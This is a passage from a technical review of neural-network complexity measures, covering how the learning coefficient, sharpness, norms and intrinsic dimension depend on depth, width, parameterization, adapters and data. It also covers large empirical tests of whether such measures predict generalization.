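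The drop is the same for every solution, so we can add $m/2$ back. It hardly matters in practice, because it is only $1/d$ of the layer's coefficient, or 0.13% at a width of 768. Detecting it by sampling is hard even in tiny models. With 12 inputs, the measured drop agreed with the prediction for small $m$, but at $m = 10$ it was $3.68 \pm 2.07$ instead of the predicted 5.0. The estimates clustered near 3 and between 7 and 8, depending on the random seed, which Chun treats as a failure of the estimator.

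In practice, LayerNorms usually multiply each value by a learned gain and add a learned shift. Chun's experiments leave out both. If we hold the gain and shift fixed, the shift generally moves the inputs off the plane through the origin. By an extension of Chun's theorem, the drop then remains only if the next layer has a bias.

The estimate can also fall when, in theory, it should not. Chun placed the inputs on a plane with a bump in it. Any bump, however small, should restore the full coefficient. But with a narrow bump of height 1, where few data points lay, the estimate was 10.04, compared with 9.94 for a flat plane and 12.05 for unrestricted inputs. An RMSNorm network whose activations happen to have means close to zero might therefore get nearly the same reduction as a LayerNorm network, and correcting only the LayerNorm network's estimate would introduce an error.

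### Depth in linear networks

We can change the depth of a deep linear network without changing the function it computes. The table shows the results of Miki Aoyagi's formula for networks whose layers all have width 1,000. The rank of the target matrix is the number of independent directions that the function passes on.

| Layers | Weights | $\lambda$, rank 250 | $\lambda$, rank 500 | $\lambda$, rank 1,000 |
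|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 million | 500,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 2 million | 429,688 | 468,750 | 500,000 |
| 10 | 10 million | 373,438 | 443,750 | 500,000 |
| 100 | 100 million | 360,788 | 438,125 | 500,000 |

Adding layers lowers $\lambda$ when the target has low rank and leaves it unchanged when the target has full rank. No constant offset can correct for this, because the shift depends on the target. In a linear network we could calculate the correction from the rank, but nobody has a similar formula for transformers.

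Comparing $\lambda$ across networks of different depths can also rank a simpler function as more complex. A single layer has $\lambda = 500{,}000$ even if its function has rank 1 and passes on only one number, while a ten-layer network that computes a function of rank 500 has $\lambda = 443{,}750$. The ranking does correctly show which Bayesian learner needs more data, since the deep architecture's prior favours low-rank functions.

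Lau and colleagues plot $\lambda$ for many random linear networks and observe that it decreases with depth. Their plot exaggerates the effect of depth itself, because the deeper networks in it also compute lower-rank functions. They drew each layer's width at random from 100 to 2,000 and the rank from zero up to the smallest width. A network with 800 hidden layers almost certainly has one barely wider than 100, so its function has a rank of about 100 at most. With two hidden layers, the narrowest width averages around 500.

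They also raise the possibility that the coefficient depends less on the architecture in neural networks than in contrived models, because a network's weights act more like source code than like tuning constants. Linear networks partly support this idea. For equal widths, depth changes $\lambda$ by at most a factor of two, which is modest but enough to reorder functions.

### Adapters in a frozen network

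Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a network by adding a product of two thin matrices, $BA$, to a frozen weight matrix. If the frozen matrix is $m \times d$ and both the product and the true update have rank $r$, the classical formula for a model of this shape gives $\lambda = r(m+d-r)/2$. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) shows that this formula can fail because the frozen layers keep some updates from affecting the network's output.

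Suppose the layer receives activations $h(x)$, and $g(x)$ measures how strongly the network's single output responds to each of the layer's outputs. To first order, an update $\Delta W$ changes the network's output by $g(x)^{\mathsf T}\,\Delta W\,h(x)$. An update for which this change is zero on every input does not affect the loss. Ferry and colleagues work out a case with a $2 \times 2$ matrix and $r = 1$, where the true update has a 1 in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere.

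| Entries of the update that never affect the output | $\lambda$ | Multiplicity |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3/2 | 1 |
| top right | 1 | 1 |
| top right and bottom left | 1 | 2 |

The adapter has the same four weights in each row, and only the frozen network differs. Hiding a second entry doesn't lower $\lambda$ further, so we can't get the correction by counting hidden entries either.

They found the same dependence by sampling. In one experiment, they adapted a small digit-reading network to rotated images, one layer at a time. The estimates fell from the first hidden layer to the fourth, although the last three layers have the same shape and therefore the same classical value of 160. Their theory treats the network as linear in the update. This approximation was accurate early in fine-tuning, but by the end its error was about as large as the change in output.

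In an experiment on RoBERTa, a language model with layers of width 768, every estimate for a rank-8 adapter was below 256, far below the classical value of 6,112. Much of this gap probably comes from the small sample of 512 training pairs. Each pair supplies one number to fit and can determine at most one direction, which limits the quadratic part of the estimate to 256 however the frozen network behaves. The differences between layers are better evidence, since all the layers had the same data and adapter size.

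The shift in $\lambda$ between layers reflects a real difference in which updates can matter. An adapter's coefficient therefore depends on the adapter, the frozen network and the fine-tuning data, so comparing adapters in two different base models also compares the models.

### Width and the units of the weights

Sharpness depends on width through a choice that people rarely mention when they report it, which is how the size of the weights scales with the number of units. To see the effect, we can widen the two-weight model to $N$ hidden units:

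$$f(x) = \frac1s\sum_{i=1}^N a_ib_i\,x.$$

The usual schemes, called parameterizations, differ in the constant $s$, the starting weights and the learning rate:

- The standard parameterization has $s = 1$ and starts the output weights $b_i$ with variance $1/N$.
- The neural tangent parameterization starts every weight with variance 1 and has $s = \sqrt N$.
- The maximal-update parameterization, or μP, also starts every weight with variance 1, but it has $s = N$ and a learning rate proportional to $N$.

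Suppose we train each version with very small steps until $f(x) = x$. The largest Hessian eigenvalue at the solution is $2\sum_i(a_i^2+b_i^2)/s^2$. If the weights start with variance 1, solving the training equations gives $\sum_i(a_i^2+b_i^2) \approx 2\sqrt{N^2+s^2}$ for large $N$. In the standard version, this sum stays close to $N$.

| Width $N$ | Standard | Neural tangent | μP | μP, multiplied by $N$ |
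|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | 4.0 | 0.057 | 5.7 |
| 10,000 | 20,000 | 4.0 | 0.00057 | 5.7 |

All of these networks compute the same function. The wider network is 100 times as sharp in the standard parameterization and one hundredth as sharp in μP. Multiplying the μP values by $N$ removes the dependence on width. The factor comes from a change of units. Gradient descent on $w$ with learning rate $\eta_0N$ is the same as gradient descent on $w/\sqrt N$ with learning rate $\eta_0$, and the curvature with respect to $w/\sqrt N$ is $N$ times the curvature with respect to $w$.

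Noci, Meterez and colleagues (2024), in *Super Consistency of Neural Network Landscapes and Learning Rate Transfer*, measured this rescaled sharpness in real networks. Under μP, it rose during training to nearly the same value at every width and stayed there. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, that value was close to $2/\eta_0$, the edge of stability. Under the neural tangent parameterization, sharpness fell as width grew. They attribute the difference to feature learning, or how much the hidden units change during training. Under μP, the hidden units keep changing at any width, so the sharpness can climb to the threshold, whereas in very wide neural tangent networks they hardly change and the sharpness stays near its starting value, as in the table.

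The μP networks had equal sharpness across widths, but their losses drifted apart during training, with the wider networks reaching lower loss. The smaller Hessian eigenvalues also settled at lower values in narrower networks, so the trace may depend on width even where the largest eigenvalue does not. Multiplying the sharpness by $N$ corrects the units, but the result mostly reflects the learning rate.

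The scale of the weights also complicates sampling. Lau and colleagues had to reduce their sampler's step size from $5\times10^{-7}$ for linear networks with about 1,000 weights to $2\times10^{-8}$ for those with about 100 million. They suggest that μP might reduce the need to retune the sampler for each size.

In *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, Filatov, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained language models with many combinations of learning rate and batch size and examined the output matrix, which has one row per token in the vocabulary. They calculated its norm by multiplying the width $d$ by the root mean square of the entries in each row and taking the largest result. In every setup, the best run ended with a norm near $2^7$, or 128. This held for datasets of $2^{31}$ to $2^{37}$ tokens and for models up to 12 times as wide or 32 times as deep as the smallest, although norms tend to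 grow as training continues. A norm near 128 was necessary for the best loss but not sufficient, since some poor combinations of learning rate and batch size reached it too.

This norm is about the same for all well-tuned networks, so it cannot rank them by complexity. But it does show why comparing raw weights would be misleading. If $d$ times the typical entry is 128, the squared length of the row is $128^2/d$, which is 12 times smaller for the network that is 12 times as wide. A measure based on squared weights would therefore make the wider network look simpler.

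### The intrinsic dimension of fine-tuning

Chunyuan Li and colleagues introduced intrinsic dimension in 2018. To measure it, we choose $k$ random directions in weight space and train only $k$ numbers, which set how far the weights move along each direction, instead of training every weight. The intrinsic dimension is the smallest $k$ for which this reaches some fraction, usually 90%, of the performance of ordinary training.

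*Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta, 2020) measured the intrinsic dimension of pretrained language models. For RoBERTa, training 200 parameters was enough to reach 90% of full performance on MRPC, a task of judging whether two sentences are paraphrases. After the same number of pretraining updates, larger models tended to have lower intrinsic dimensions.

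The 200 numbers describe a change to a pretrained model that the recipient must already have, much as a prequential code that starts from a pretrained network leaves out the bits in its weights. A larger model may need a smaller change because it already contains more of what the task requires, so its lower intrinsic dimension does not show that it is simpler. The fall in intrinsic dimension reflects a real property of the model and task together, and adding an offset for model size would not turn it into a measure of the whole model.

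The 90% threshold also changes with the model. If full fine-tuning gets 90% of answers right, the threshold is 81%, which allows almost twice as many errors. A model that reaches 80% has a threshold of 72%, so the two intrinsic dimensions refer to different levels of accuracy. Using the same accuracy threshold for every model would be better for comparing sizes.

### Totals and values per parameter

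Dividing by the number of parameters to compare models of different sizes can add more distortion than it removes. The one-layer and ten-layer linear networks that computed the same rank-250 function had coefficients of 500,000 and 373,438, a difference of 25%. Per parameter, the values are 0.5 and 0.037, which differ by a factor of 13.

In small language models, most of the parameters are weights for the vocabulary. Each token has a row of weights at the input, called its embedding, and usually another at the output. The transformer layers have about $12 \times \text{width}^2 \times \text{layers}$ weights, according to an approximation in *Neural Scaling Universality* (2026). The table applies this formula to Pythia models. The dimensions of the three smallest come from *Mechanisms of Width Scaling in Normalized Residual Networks* (2026), and those of the others from *Measuring Structured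 Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026).

| Pythia model | Layers | Width | Weights in the layers | Share of all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 6 | 128 | 1.2 million | 8% |
| 31M | 6 | 256 | 4.7 million | 15% |
| 70M | 6 | 512 | 19 million | 27% |
| 410M | 24 | 1,024 | 302 million | 74% |
| 1B | 16 | 2,048 | 805 million | 81% |
| 1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 1.2 billion | 86% |

If each weight in the layers adds 0.01 to $\lambda$ and the embeddings add nothing, the coefficient per parameter is 0.0008 for the 14M model and 0.0086 for the 1.4B model. It rises tenfold, although the layers are equally complex per weight. Dividing by only the weights in the layers would remove this difference, but it would make the smallest models look too complex if the embeddings did contribute.

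How much the embeddings contribute to $\lambda$ depends on the data. If a token never occurs in the measurement data, its input embedding row has no effect on the loss, so it adds nothing to $\lambda$. For rare tokens, the temperature also matters, since Chen and Murfet expect rarer token pairs to start affecting the estimate as the inverse temperature rises.

The total is the right number for estimating how much data a Bayesian learner needs, because the expected excess loss is $\lambda/n$. The value per parameter is more relevant to how many bits we can save on each weight. I would rather use neither to compare what the layers have learned, but there is no standard alternative.

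The closest candidate is the weight-refined local learning coefficient from *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025). It lets a chosen set of weights vary and holds the rest fixed, so it can leave out the embeddings.

Even models in the same family usually differ in more than size. In the Pythia family, the peak learning rate falls from 0.001 for the three smallest models to 0.0002 for the 1.4B model, and the 1B model has fewer layers than the 410M model. A trend across these models therefore combines the effects of width, depth, learning rate and vocabulary share.

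### The same weights on different data

The learning coefficient depends on the data distribution, even when the weights stay fixed. For example, at a solution of the model $c_1x_1 + c_2x_2$, $\lambda = 1$ if both inputs vary independently, because the data then determine both weights. If we measure the loss only on examples where $x_2 = 0$, the second weight has no effect and $\lambda = 1/2$.

Wang and colleagues make use of this dependence. To compute their data-refined coefficient, they replace the training distribution with another one in both the sampling and the loss. They trained a two-layer transformer on part of the Pile, a large collection of text, and measured the coefficient of each attention head on the Pile and on code from GitHub.

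Two of the heads were induction heads, which continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Their coefficients on the Pile were almost identical at the end of training, but on code one was clearly higher. When the researchers switched off each head in turn, the one with the higher coefficient mattered more for patterns of punctuation and special characters. Several heads that had memorized common short phrases had lower coefficients on code than on the Pile.

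The measure depends on the data distribution as well as the model, so these shifts occur without any error or change in the solution. Correcting for them with an offset would remove the information that the measurement was meant to provide. If two models were trained on different datasets, we can measure both on the same third dataset, but the result then describes only the structure that matters on that dataset. One model may also be further from a minimum there than the other, which lowers its estimate. Wang and colleagues trust the order of their estimates more than the values.

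### Harder tasks

We expect harder tasks to need more complex solutions. Lakkapragada (2025), in *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions*, estimated the coefficient for three families of tasks with adjustable difficulty. The coefficient grew with difficulty in all three, but the models also got larger as the tasks got harder.

The clearest example is the family of two-layer linear networks with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and $r$ hidden units. In theory, $\lambda = 100r - 0.5r^2$ if the target also has rank $r$. The fitted curve contained the terms $87.3r - 0.43r^2$, so it had the right shape, but its coefficients were about 13% too small.

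Aoyagi's formula lets us separate the effect of the task from the effect of the model. The table compares networks with a fixed 100 hidden units to networks whose hidden layer grows with the rank of the target.

| Rank of the target | $\lambda$, hidden units equal to rank | $\lambda$, 100 hidden units |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 950 | 3,988 |
| 50 | 3,750 | 4,688 |
| 90 | 4,950 | 4,988 |

From rank 10 to rank 90, $\lambda$ grows fivefold if the network grows too, but only by 25% if the network stays the same size. Most of the growth in the experiment therefore comes from adding hidden units, while the 25% increase reflects the solution.

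The second family consists of autoencoders, networks that pass their input through a narrow layer and then reconstruct it. Lakkapragada used inputs that vary in $r$ directions and a narrow layer of $r$ units, and found that the estimate rose almost linearly with $r$. We would expect this if the estimate simply followed the weight counts, since each extra unit in the narrow layer adds 256 weights, excluding biases, and each extra direction in the data makes another 128 weights in the first layer matter. Lakkapragada, however, calls the result peculiar because such networks have many symmetries.

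For polynomials of degree $k$, the estimates fell below the theoretical value of about $k/2$, and fell further when the inputs covered a narrower range. The estimator's limited resolution probably explains this. The curvature for the coefficient of $x^{10}$ is about a million times smaller when the inputs lie between $-0.5$ and $0.5$ than when they lie between $-1$ and $1$, so that coefficient is effectively free during sampling. The 500 training examples also cannot determine more than 500 coefficients, and the degrees went up to 1,000. Lakkapragada's explanation, that different polynomials can agree on a limited range and so make the model singular, cannot be right because two polynomials that agree on a whole interval have the same coefficients.

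Lakkapragada also compared architectures on the same task, fitting sine waves. A wide ReLU network had a lower estimated learning coefficient $\lambda$ than a linear regression on sines and cosines, which is the natural model for this task. He gives no figures, and the estimator's resolution could have lowered the ReLU network's score. The ranking is still possible in theory, because every coefficient of the regression adds one half to $\lambda$ even if it isn't needed to fit the target, while unused units in a ReLU network can add less.

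## Tests of whether complexity measures rank different networks correctly

For most real networks, no formula gives the effect of depth or width on a complexity measure, so researchers test measures by experiment. They train many networks, rank them by the measure, and check whether the ranking matches how well the networks predict new data. They usually judge this by the generalization gap, which is the error rate on new data minus the error rate on the training data. If simpler networks generalize better, networks with a lower value of the measure should have a smaller gap.

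### The ranking test and its controls

Kendall's rank correlation compares every pair of networks. A pair agrees if the network with the higher measure also has the larger gap, and

$$\tau = \frac{\text{agreeing pairs} - \text{disagreeing pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

Suppose we train four networks, using two depths and two batch sizes.

| Network | Layers | Batch size | Measure | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
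| P | 8 | 32 | 1 | 10% |
| Q | 8 | 128 | 2 | 12% |
| R | 2 | 32 | 4 | 18% |
| S | 2 | 128 | 3 | 20% |

The measure ranks five of the six pairs correctly and only R and S incorrectly, so $\tau = (5-1)/6 = 0.67$. But it mostly detects differences in depth. For the two pairs that differ only in batch size, it ranks P and Q correctly but R and S incorrectly, which is no better than guessing.

*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) introduced a control for this. For each hyperparameter (a setting chosen before training), it computes the correlation among networks that differ only in that setting, then averages the results. In the example, the correlation is 1 for depth and 0 for batch size, so the average, written $\Psi$, is 0.5. In the paper's experiments, a measure that captured depth perfectly and was otherwise random would have $\tau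 = 0.36$ but $\Psi = 0.11$.

They also trained every network to the same training loss. Some networks fit the training data faster than others, so with a fixed number of training steps the loss alone would have predicted much of the ranking. They left out data augmentation because augmented networks often could not reach the target loss and also generalized better, so any measure that reflected the loss would have seemed to predict generalization.

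Because of this control, $\Psi$ leaves out almost all the pairs. Seven hyperparameters with three values each give 2,187 networks and about 2.4 million pairs, but only 15,309 pairs (0.6%) differ in a single hyperparameter. $\Psi$ therefore doesn't test comparisons between networks that differ in several ways at once, as two models from different laboratories usually do.

### Norms and margins

Many of the measures in these studies are norms, which summarize the size of the weights. Researchers use both the Frobenius norm of each weight matrix and its spectral norm, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The product of the spectral norms of all the layers limits how fast a ReLU network's output can change with its input. To compute the path norm, researchers multiply the squared weights along each path from an input to an output, then add up the products.

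These norms respond differently to ReLU rescaling. Take a network that computes $\max(0, x_1) + \max(0, x_2)$ with two hidden units and four nonzero weights, all equal to 1. Then multiply the first unit's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared weights | 4 | 102.01 |
| Product of spectral norms | 1.41 | 10.05 |
| Path norm | 2 | 2 |

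The product of spectral norms would have stayed the same if we had rescaled the whole layer, but only the path norm stays the same when we rescale a single unit.

The margin of a training example is the logit of the correct class minus the largest other logit. Jiang and colleagues summarize a network by the 10th percentile of its margins. Under many theories, networks with large margins should generalize better, because their outputs can change more before they misclassify an example. Doubling the output weights doubles both the margin and the product of spectral norms without changing any prediction, so theorists often use their ratio.

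### More than 10,000 image classifiers

Jiang and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, varying batch size, dropout (randomly switching off units during training), learning rate, depth, optimizer, weight decay and width. They repeated the experiment five times and ran it once more on SVHN, a dataset of house number photos. All the networks used batch normalization. Before measuring anything, the researchers merged each normalization layer into the weights in front of it, which removes the arbitrary scale of those weights.

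The table shows how strongly some of the roughly 40 measures correlate with the gap. The last row is a benchmark made by adding random noise of 2 percentage points to the true gap.

| Measure | Only depth varies | Only width varies | All pairs ($\tau$) | $\Psi$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimension (bound) | −0.91 | −0.17 | −0.25 | −0.15 |
| Bound based on spectral norms | −0.91 | −0.24 | −0.54 | −0.43 |
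| Fisher-Rao norm | −0.55 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.15 |
| Inverse margin | 0.76 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Path norm | 0.93 | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| Worst-case sharpness, relative to weight size | 0.82 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Noisy true gap | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.49 |

Deeper networks had smaller generalization gaps, so the VC dimension ranked networks of different depths in nearly the reverse of the correct order. The spectral bound did even worse, correlating negatively with the gap for all seven hyperparameters. One reason may be dropout, which reduced the gap but seems to have increased the norms.

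Sharpness relative to weight size did best, and its $\Psi$ is even higher than that of the benchmark, the true gap with noise added. But changing one setting often changes the gap only slightly, so noise of 2 points lowers the benchmark's $\Psi$ a lot. Over all pairs, where the gaps differ more, the benchmark reaches 0.71 and sharpness only 0.48. The path norm's $\tau$ of 0.37 is about what a measure that detected only depth would get, although its $\Psi$ shows that it responds to other settings too.

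The study covers only convolutional networks on two image datasets, which Jiang and colleagues list as a limitation. This limitation mattered, because Andriushchenko and colleagues later found no consistent relationship between a similar kind of sharpness and generalization in a wider range of networks, including transformers.

### Success on average and success everywhere

A measure can have a high average correlation and still fail completely for some changes of setting. If it is always right for nine changes and always wrong for a tenth, its average correlation is still 0.8. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, 2020) argues that a theory of generalization is only as good as its worst prediction, and therefore judges each measure by its worst case.

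They compared networks across pairs of settings that differ in only one respect, such as three layers against four, and called each pair of settings an environment. They trained ten networks with different random seeds in each setting, which gives 100 pairs of networks per environment, and recorded how often the measure ranked the two networks in the wrong order. They discarded pairs whose generalization gaps differed by less than the sampling noise. In total they made about 1.6 million comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, with 24 measures.

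Every measure had at least one environment in which it was wrong every time. This is a very strict standard when there are thousands of environments, and Dziugaite and colleagues treat it as the start of the analysis. The breakdown by setting is more informative:

- Most measures correctly predicted the effect of a larger training set.
- Norm-based measures did best when the learning rate changed.
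- Most measures failed in most environments when the depth changed. A flatness measure scaled to the size of the weights did well between three and four layers but failed completely between four and five.
- Width was almost untestable. Only 328 of 4,000 environments had a detectable difference in the gap, and every measure had a worst-case error close to 100% on those.

Some of these results contradict the 2019 study, in which the spectral bound had a correlation of −0.67 with the generalization gap when the learning rate changed, and the path norm had a correlation of 0.93 when the depth changed. Dziugaite and colleagues found that, for depth on CIFAR-10, no measure did much better than chance, even on average. They point out that most of the earlier networks used dropout and theirs did not. Whether a measure can compare networks of different depths therefore seems to depend on how the networks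 were trained, which makes it harder to rely on the measure for a new pair.

### A competition to predict the gap

*NeurIPS 2020 Competition* (Jiang, Foret and colleagues, 2020) describes a contest at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, that invited anyone to submit a better measure. Entrants submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number, which should be larger for networks with larger generalization gaps. There were eight tasks on six image datasets. The organizers released two tasks to entrants, used two for a public leaderboard, and decided the result on the other four.

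The score, which runs from 0 to 1, was the conditional mutual information between the complexity measure and the generalization gap. It reflects how much the measure helps predict which of two networks has the larger gap when we already know some of their hyperparameters. The organizers took the lowest value over different sets of known hyperparameters, so a measure that only detected depth would score close to 0. However, the score ignores direction, so a measure that always ranked networks in reverse would score 1.

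*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry, which multiplied two quantities. One was the Davies-Bouldin index, which compares the spread of each class in a hidden layer with the distance between classes. The other was the network's error rate on blends of two training images from the same class. The table gives scores out of 100 on the two public tasks.

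| Measure | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Spectral norms over margin | 1.5 | 5.1 |
| Sharpness | 1.8 | 15.9 |
| Davies-Bouldin index, first layer | 1.8 | 8.0 |
| Davies-Bouldin index, third layer from the end | 25.2 | 22.2 |
| Winning product | 0.0 | 32.1 |

The winning product scored 44.0, 12.6, 9.2 and 25.9 on the final tasks, so even the best entry left most of the ranking unexplained. The index also depended heavily on the choice of layer. Natekar and Sharma used the first layer when architectures varied, although a later layer did far better on the public tasks, whose architectures they knew.

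*Predicting Deep Neural Network Generalization with Perturbation Response Curves* (2021) later reported beating the winner on five of the eight tasks by measuring how accuracy falls as disturbances to the network get larger. *On Predicting Generalization using GANs* (2021) instead trained a network to generate artificial images and tested the classifiers on those. This method beat the top three teams by a large margin on tasks that involved CIFAR-10 or VGG-like networks.

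The competition is weaker evidence about cross-model comparison than its variety suggests. Each task contained one dataset and one family of architectures, so the competition didn't test comparisons between networks trained on different datasets, such as a flower classifier and a house-number classifier. None of the networks had skip connections, which residual networks and transformers rely on.

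### Reversals between architectures

In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) reanalysed about 150 networks from the two public tasks and found a Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within every group but disappears or reverses when we pool the groups. Here is an invented case with three depths and three networks at each depth.

| Layers | Log norm | Test accuracy |
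|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 | 90%, 91%, 92% |
| 10 | 2.0, 2.1, 2.2 | 86%, 87%, 88% |
| 13 | 3.0, 3.1, 3.2 | 82%, 83%, 84% |

Of any two networks with the same depth, the one with the larger norm is more accurate, so the correlation between norm and accuracy is 1 at each depth. But only 9 of the 36 pairs of networks have the same depth. In the other 27, the network with the larger norm is less accurate, so the pooled correlation is $(9-27)/36 = -0.5$. If we leave out the 13-layer networks, it becomes $(6-9)/15 = -0.2$. The pooled correlation therefore depends on how many networks of each depth the researcher trained.

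Martin and Mahoney found this reversal in the SVHN networks. They measured scale by the average logarithm of the squared spectral norm. Within the four groups, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.01, 0.36, 0.47 and 0.60, although generalization bounds lead us to expect a negative correlation. When they pooled the groups, larger norms went with lower accuracy. In the CIFAR-10 networks, larger norms went with higher accuracy both within groups and overall.

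For each weight matrix $W$, they also measured the shape of the distribution of the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^{\mathsf T}W$ by fitting a power law, $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, to its upper tail. A smaller exponent $\alpha$ means a heavier tail, which their theory associates with better-trained networks. In the SVHN groups, the correlation of $\alpha$ with accuracy was negative, as the theory predicts, ranging from −0.25 to −0.87, but it too changed sign in the pooled data.

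Martin and Mahoney conclude that norms are better for comparing architectures and $\alpha$ for comparing training settings. They recommend combining the two by weighting each layer's $\alpha$ by the logarithm of its largest eigenvalue. The combined measure removed the reversal on SVHN but worked badly on CIFAR-10, where its correlation with accuracy, which should be negative, was between −0.06 and 0.10 in five of the six groups and 0.70 in the sixth. The evidence that norms can compare architectures is also weak, because with so few depths, any quantity that changes steadily with depth could produce the same pooled trend.

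The two correlations can both be correct despite a reversal. Someone choosing a batch size for a fixed architecture needs the correlation within groups, while someone choosing a depth needs the one between groups. Researchers who report only one correlation should state which comparison it supports.

### Larger training sets and harder data

Most generalization bounds have roughly the form $\sqrt{c/n}$, where $n$ is the number of training examples and $c$ depends on norms of the trained weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, showed that in trained networks $c$ can grow faster than $n$, so that the bound rises while the test error falls. If $c$ were proportional to $n^{1.4}$, for example, going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples would make the bound 2.5 times as large.

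Dziugaite and colleagues saw this mostly in shallow, narrow networks, for measures such as the product of Frobenius norms. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) finds no strong evidence that the bounds fail because networks have large margins only near the training data. It instead attributes the failure to uniform convergence, the requirement that a bound hold for every model in a class at once.

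Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, set out seven requirements for a theory that predicts test error. Its predictions should change correctly with:

1. the complexity of the data,
2. the size of the training set,
3. the architecture, and
4. the optimization method.

The bound should also be:

5. non-vacuous, meaning below the error of guessing,
6. efficient to compute, and
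7. rigorous.

Their own bound uses the probability that randomly chosen weights produce a function that fits all the training labels. The negative logarithm of this probability is the length of a code for the labels, with the architecture as the reference machine. They report that the bound meets requirements 1, 2, 3 and 5, with promising results on 6 and 7. The bound does not depend on the trained weights, so it cannot meet requirement 4 or compare two trained copies of one architecture, though it can compare architectures on a dataset.

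Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, ran newer tests on measures computed from trained weights. They trained a ResNet-50, a 50-layer residual network, on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. When they used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, the path norm started at about $10^5$ for small training sets and fell steadily as the sets grew. With Adam at the same learning rate, it rose and fell but stayed near 0.1. With Adam at a tenth of that learning rate, it started between $10^5$ and $10^6$ and fell by four orders of magnitude as data were added. The test error was similar in all three cases.

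The path norm can therefore be unstable even though ReLU rescaling does not change it. Zhang and Louis suggest that Adam keeps enlarging the logits after the network classifies every training example correctly. Dividing by the margin did not remove the instability.

They found the opposite fault in a measure based on PAC-Bayes theory, which combines the size of the weights with the amount of noise they can tolerate. It was much less sensitive to the optimizer, but it gave nearly the same values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks' errors on them were very different. A measure like this might rank networks trained on one dataset, but we cannot use it to tell which of two datasets led to the more complex solution.

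### How much carries over to language models

The large studies used image classifiers that had fitted their training sets almost perfectly. *Flatness After All?* (2025) tests a soft count of the Fisher matrix's eigenvalues, similar to MacKay's count, and finds a rank correlation of 0.84 with the generalization gap. The correlation fell to 0.78 and 0.68 with two cheaper approximations of the matrix, so a poor estimate can make a good measure look worse than it is. A single correlation also doesn't show which differences between networks the measure detects. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* instead tests measures in pairs and counts how often the actual results violate the ordering that the two measures jointly predict.

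The generalization gap is a poor target for testing complexity measures on language models. During pretraining, a model usually sees most of its text only once, so its training loss is measured on mostly new text and the gap is close to zero. Ranking models by such a small gap would mostly rank noise. The bound in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* shrinks with scale because the variance of the loss and the error from rounding the weights both fall while the number of parameters per token stays constant. But this trend doesn't show whether any measure ranks individual models correctly.

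One could instead rank networks by their performance on unfamiliar tasks, but the ranking would then depend on the task. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) compared the same checkpoints on many pairs of datasets and found that the correlation between results on the two datasets was usually low, though higher for larger models. A complexity measure that ranked the checkpoints correctly on one dataset would therefore often rank them wrongly on another.

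*Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) notes that language models that do better on familiar data usually do better on unfamiliar data too, so it removes the effect of familiar-data performance before correlating results on two unfamiliar test sets. Tests of complexity measures need the same control, especially when they compare checkpoints from one training run. For images, *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) extends the 2019 method to corrupted and perturbed test pictures. It avoids a single pooled correlation, which large differences in architecture could dominate.

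The image studies are relevant to language models mainly for their method and its pitfalls. Pooled correlations can reverse in both image classifiers and language models, for the same arithmetical reason. The finding that sharpness performs best has little support outside convolutional networks. In language models, neither Andriushchenko and colleagues' measure of sharpness nor Chen, Chang and Chaudhari's learning capacity predicted errors well.

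### Whether generalization is the right target

All these tests assume that a good complexity measure predicts generalization. One reason to require this is that test error is easy to measure and hard to dispute. Another is that the argument for many of the measures was that simpler networks should generalize better, and that argument no longer supports a measure that fails the test.

But predicting the gap doesn't require measuring complexity. The most successful competition entries tested networks on blended or artificial images, which served as a substitute test set. Dziugaite and colleagues point out that a real test set predicts the error better than any theory but doesn't explain it. They also give an example of a norm that predicts error without causing it. The length of the weight vector appears in a valid bound for a linear classifier that separates the classes as widely as possible,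 but multiplying the vector by 10 afterwards doesn't change any of the classifier's decisions.

A correct measure of complexity could fail the test. A network trained on a million examples has usually learned more than one trained on a thousand, and it also has a smaller generalization gap. A measure of learned structure should rank the first network as more complex, and would therefore fail the test. On this view, Nagarajan and Kolter's result is a serious problem for bounds but not necessarily for norms as measures of complexity. Even in Watanabe's theory, the learning coefficient ranks learners by expected error only if they have the same amount of data.

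We can instead test measures on networks whose complexity we know in advance. Hitchcock and Hoogland did this for the learning coefficient with deep linear networks. Neyshabur and colleagues used a rougher version of this test, requiring a measure to be higher for networks trained on random labels than for those trained on real ones, since random labels have no pattern for a network to exploit.

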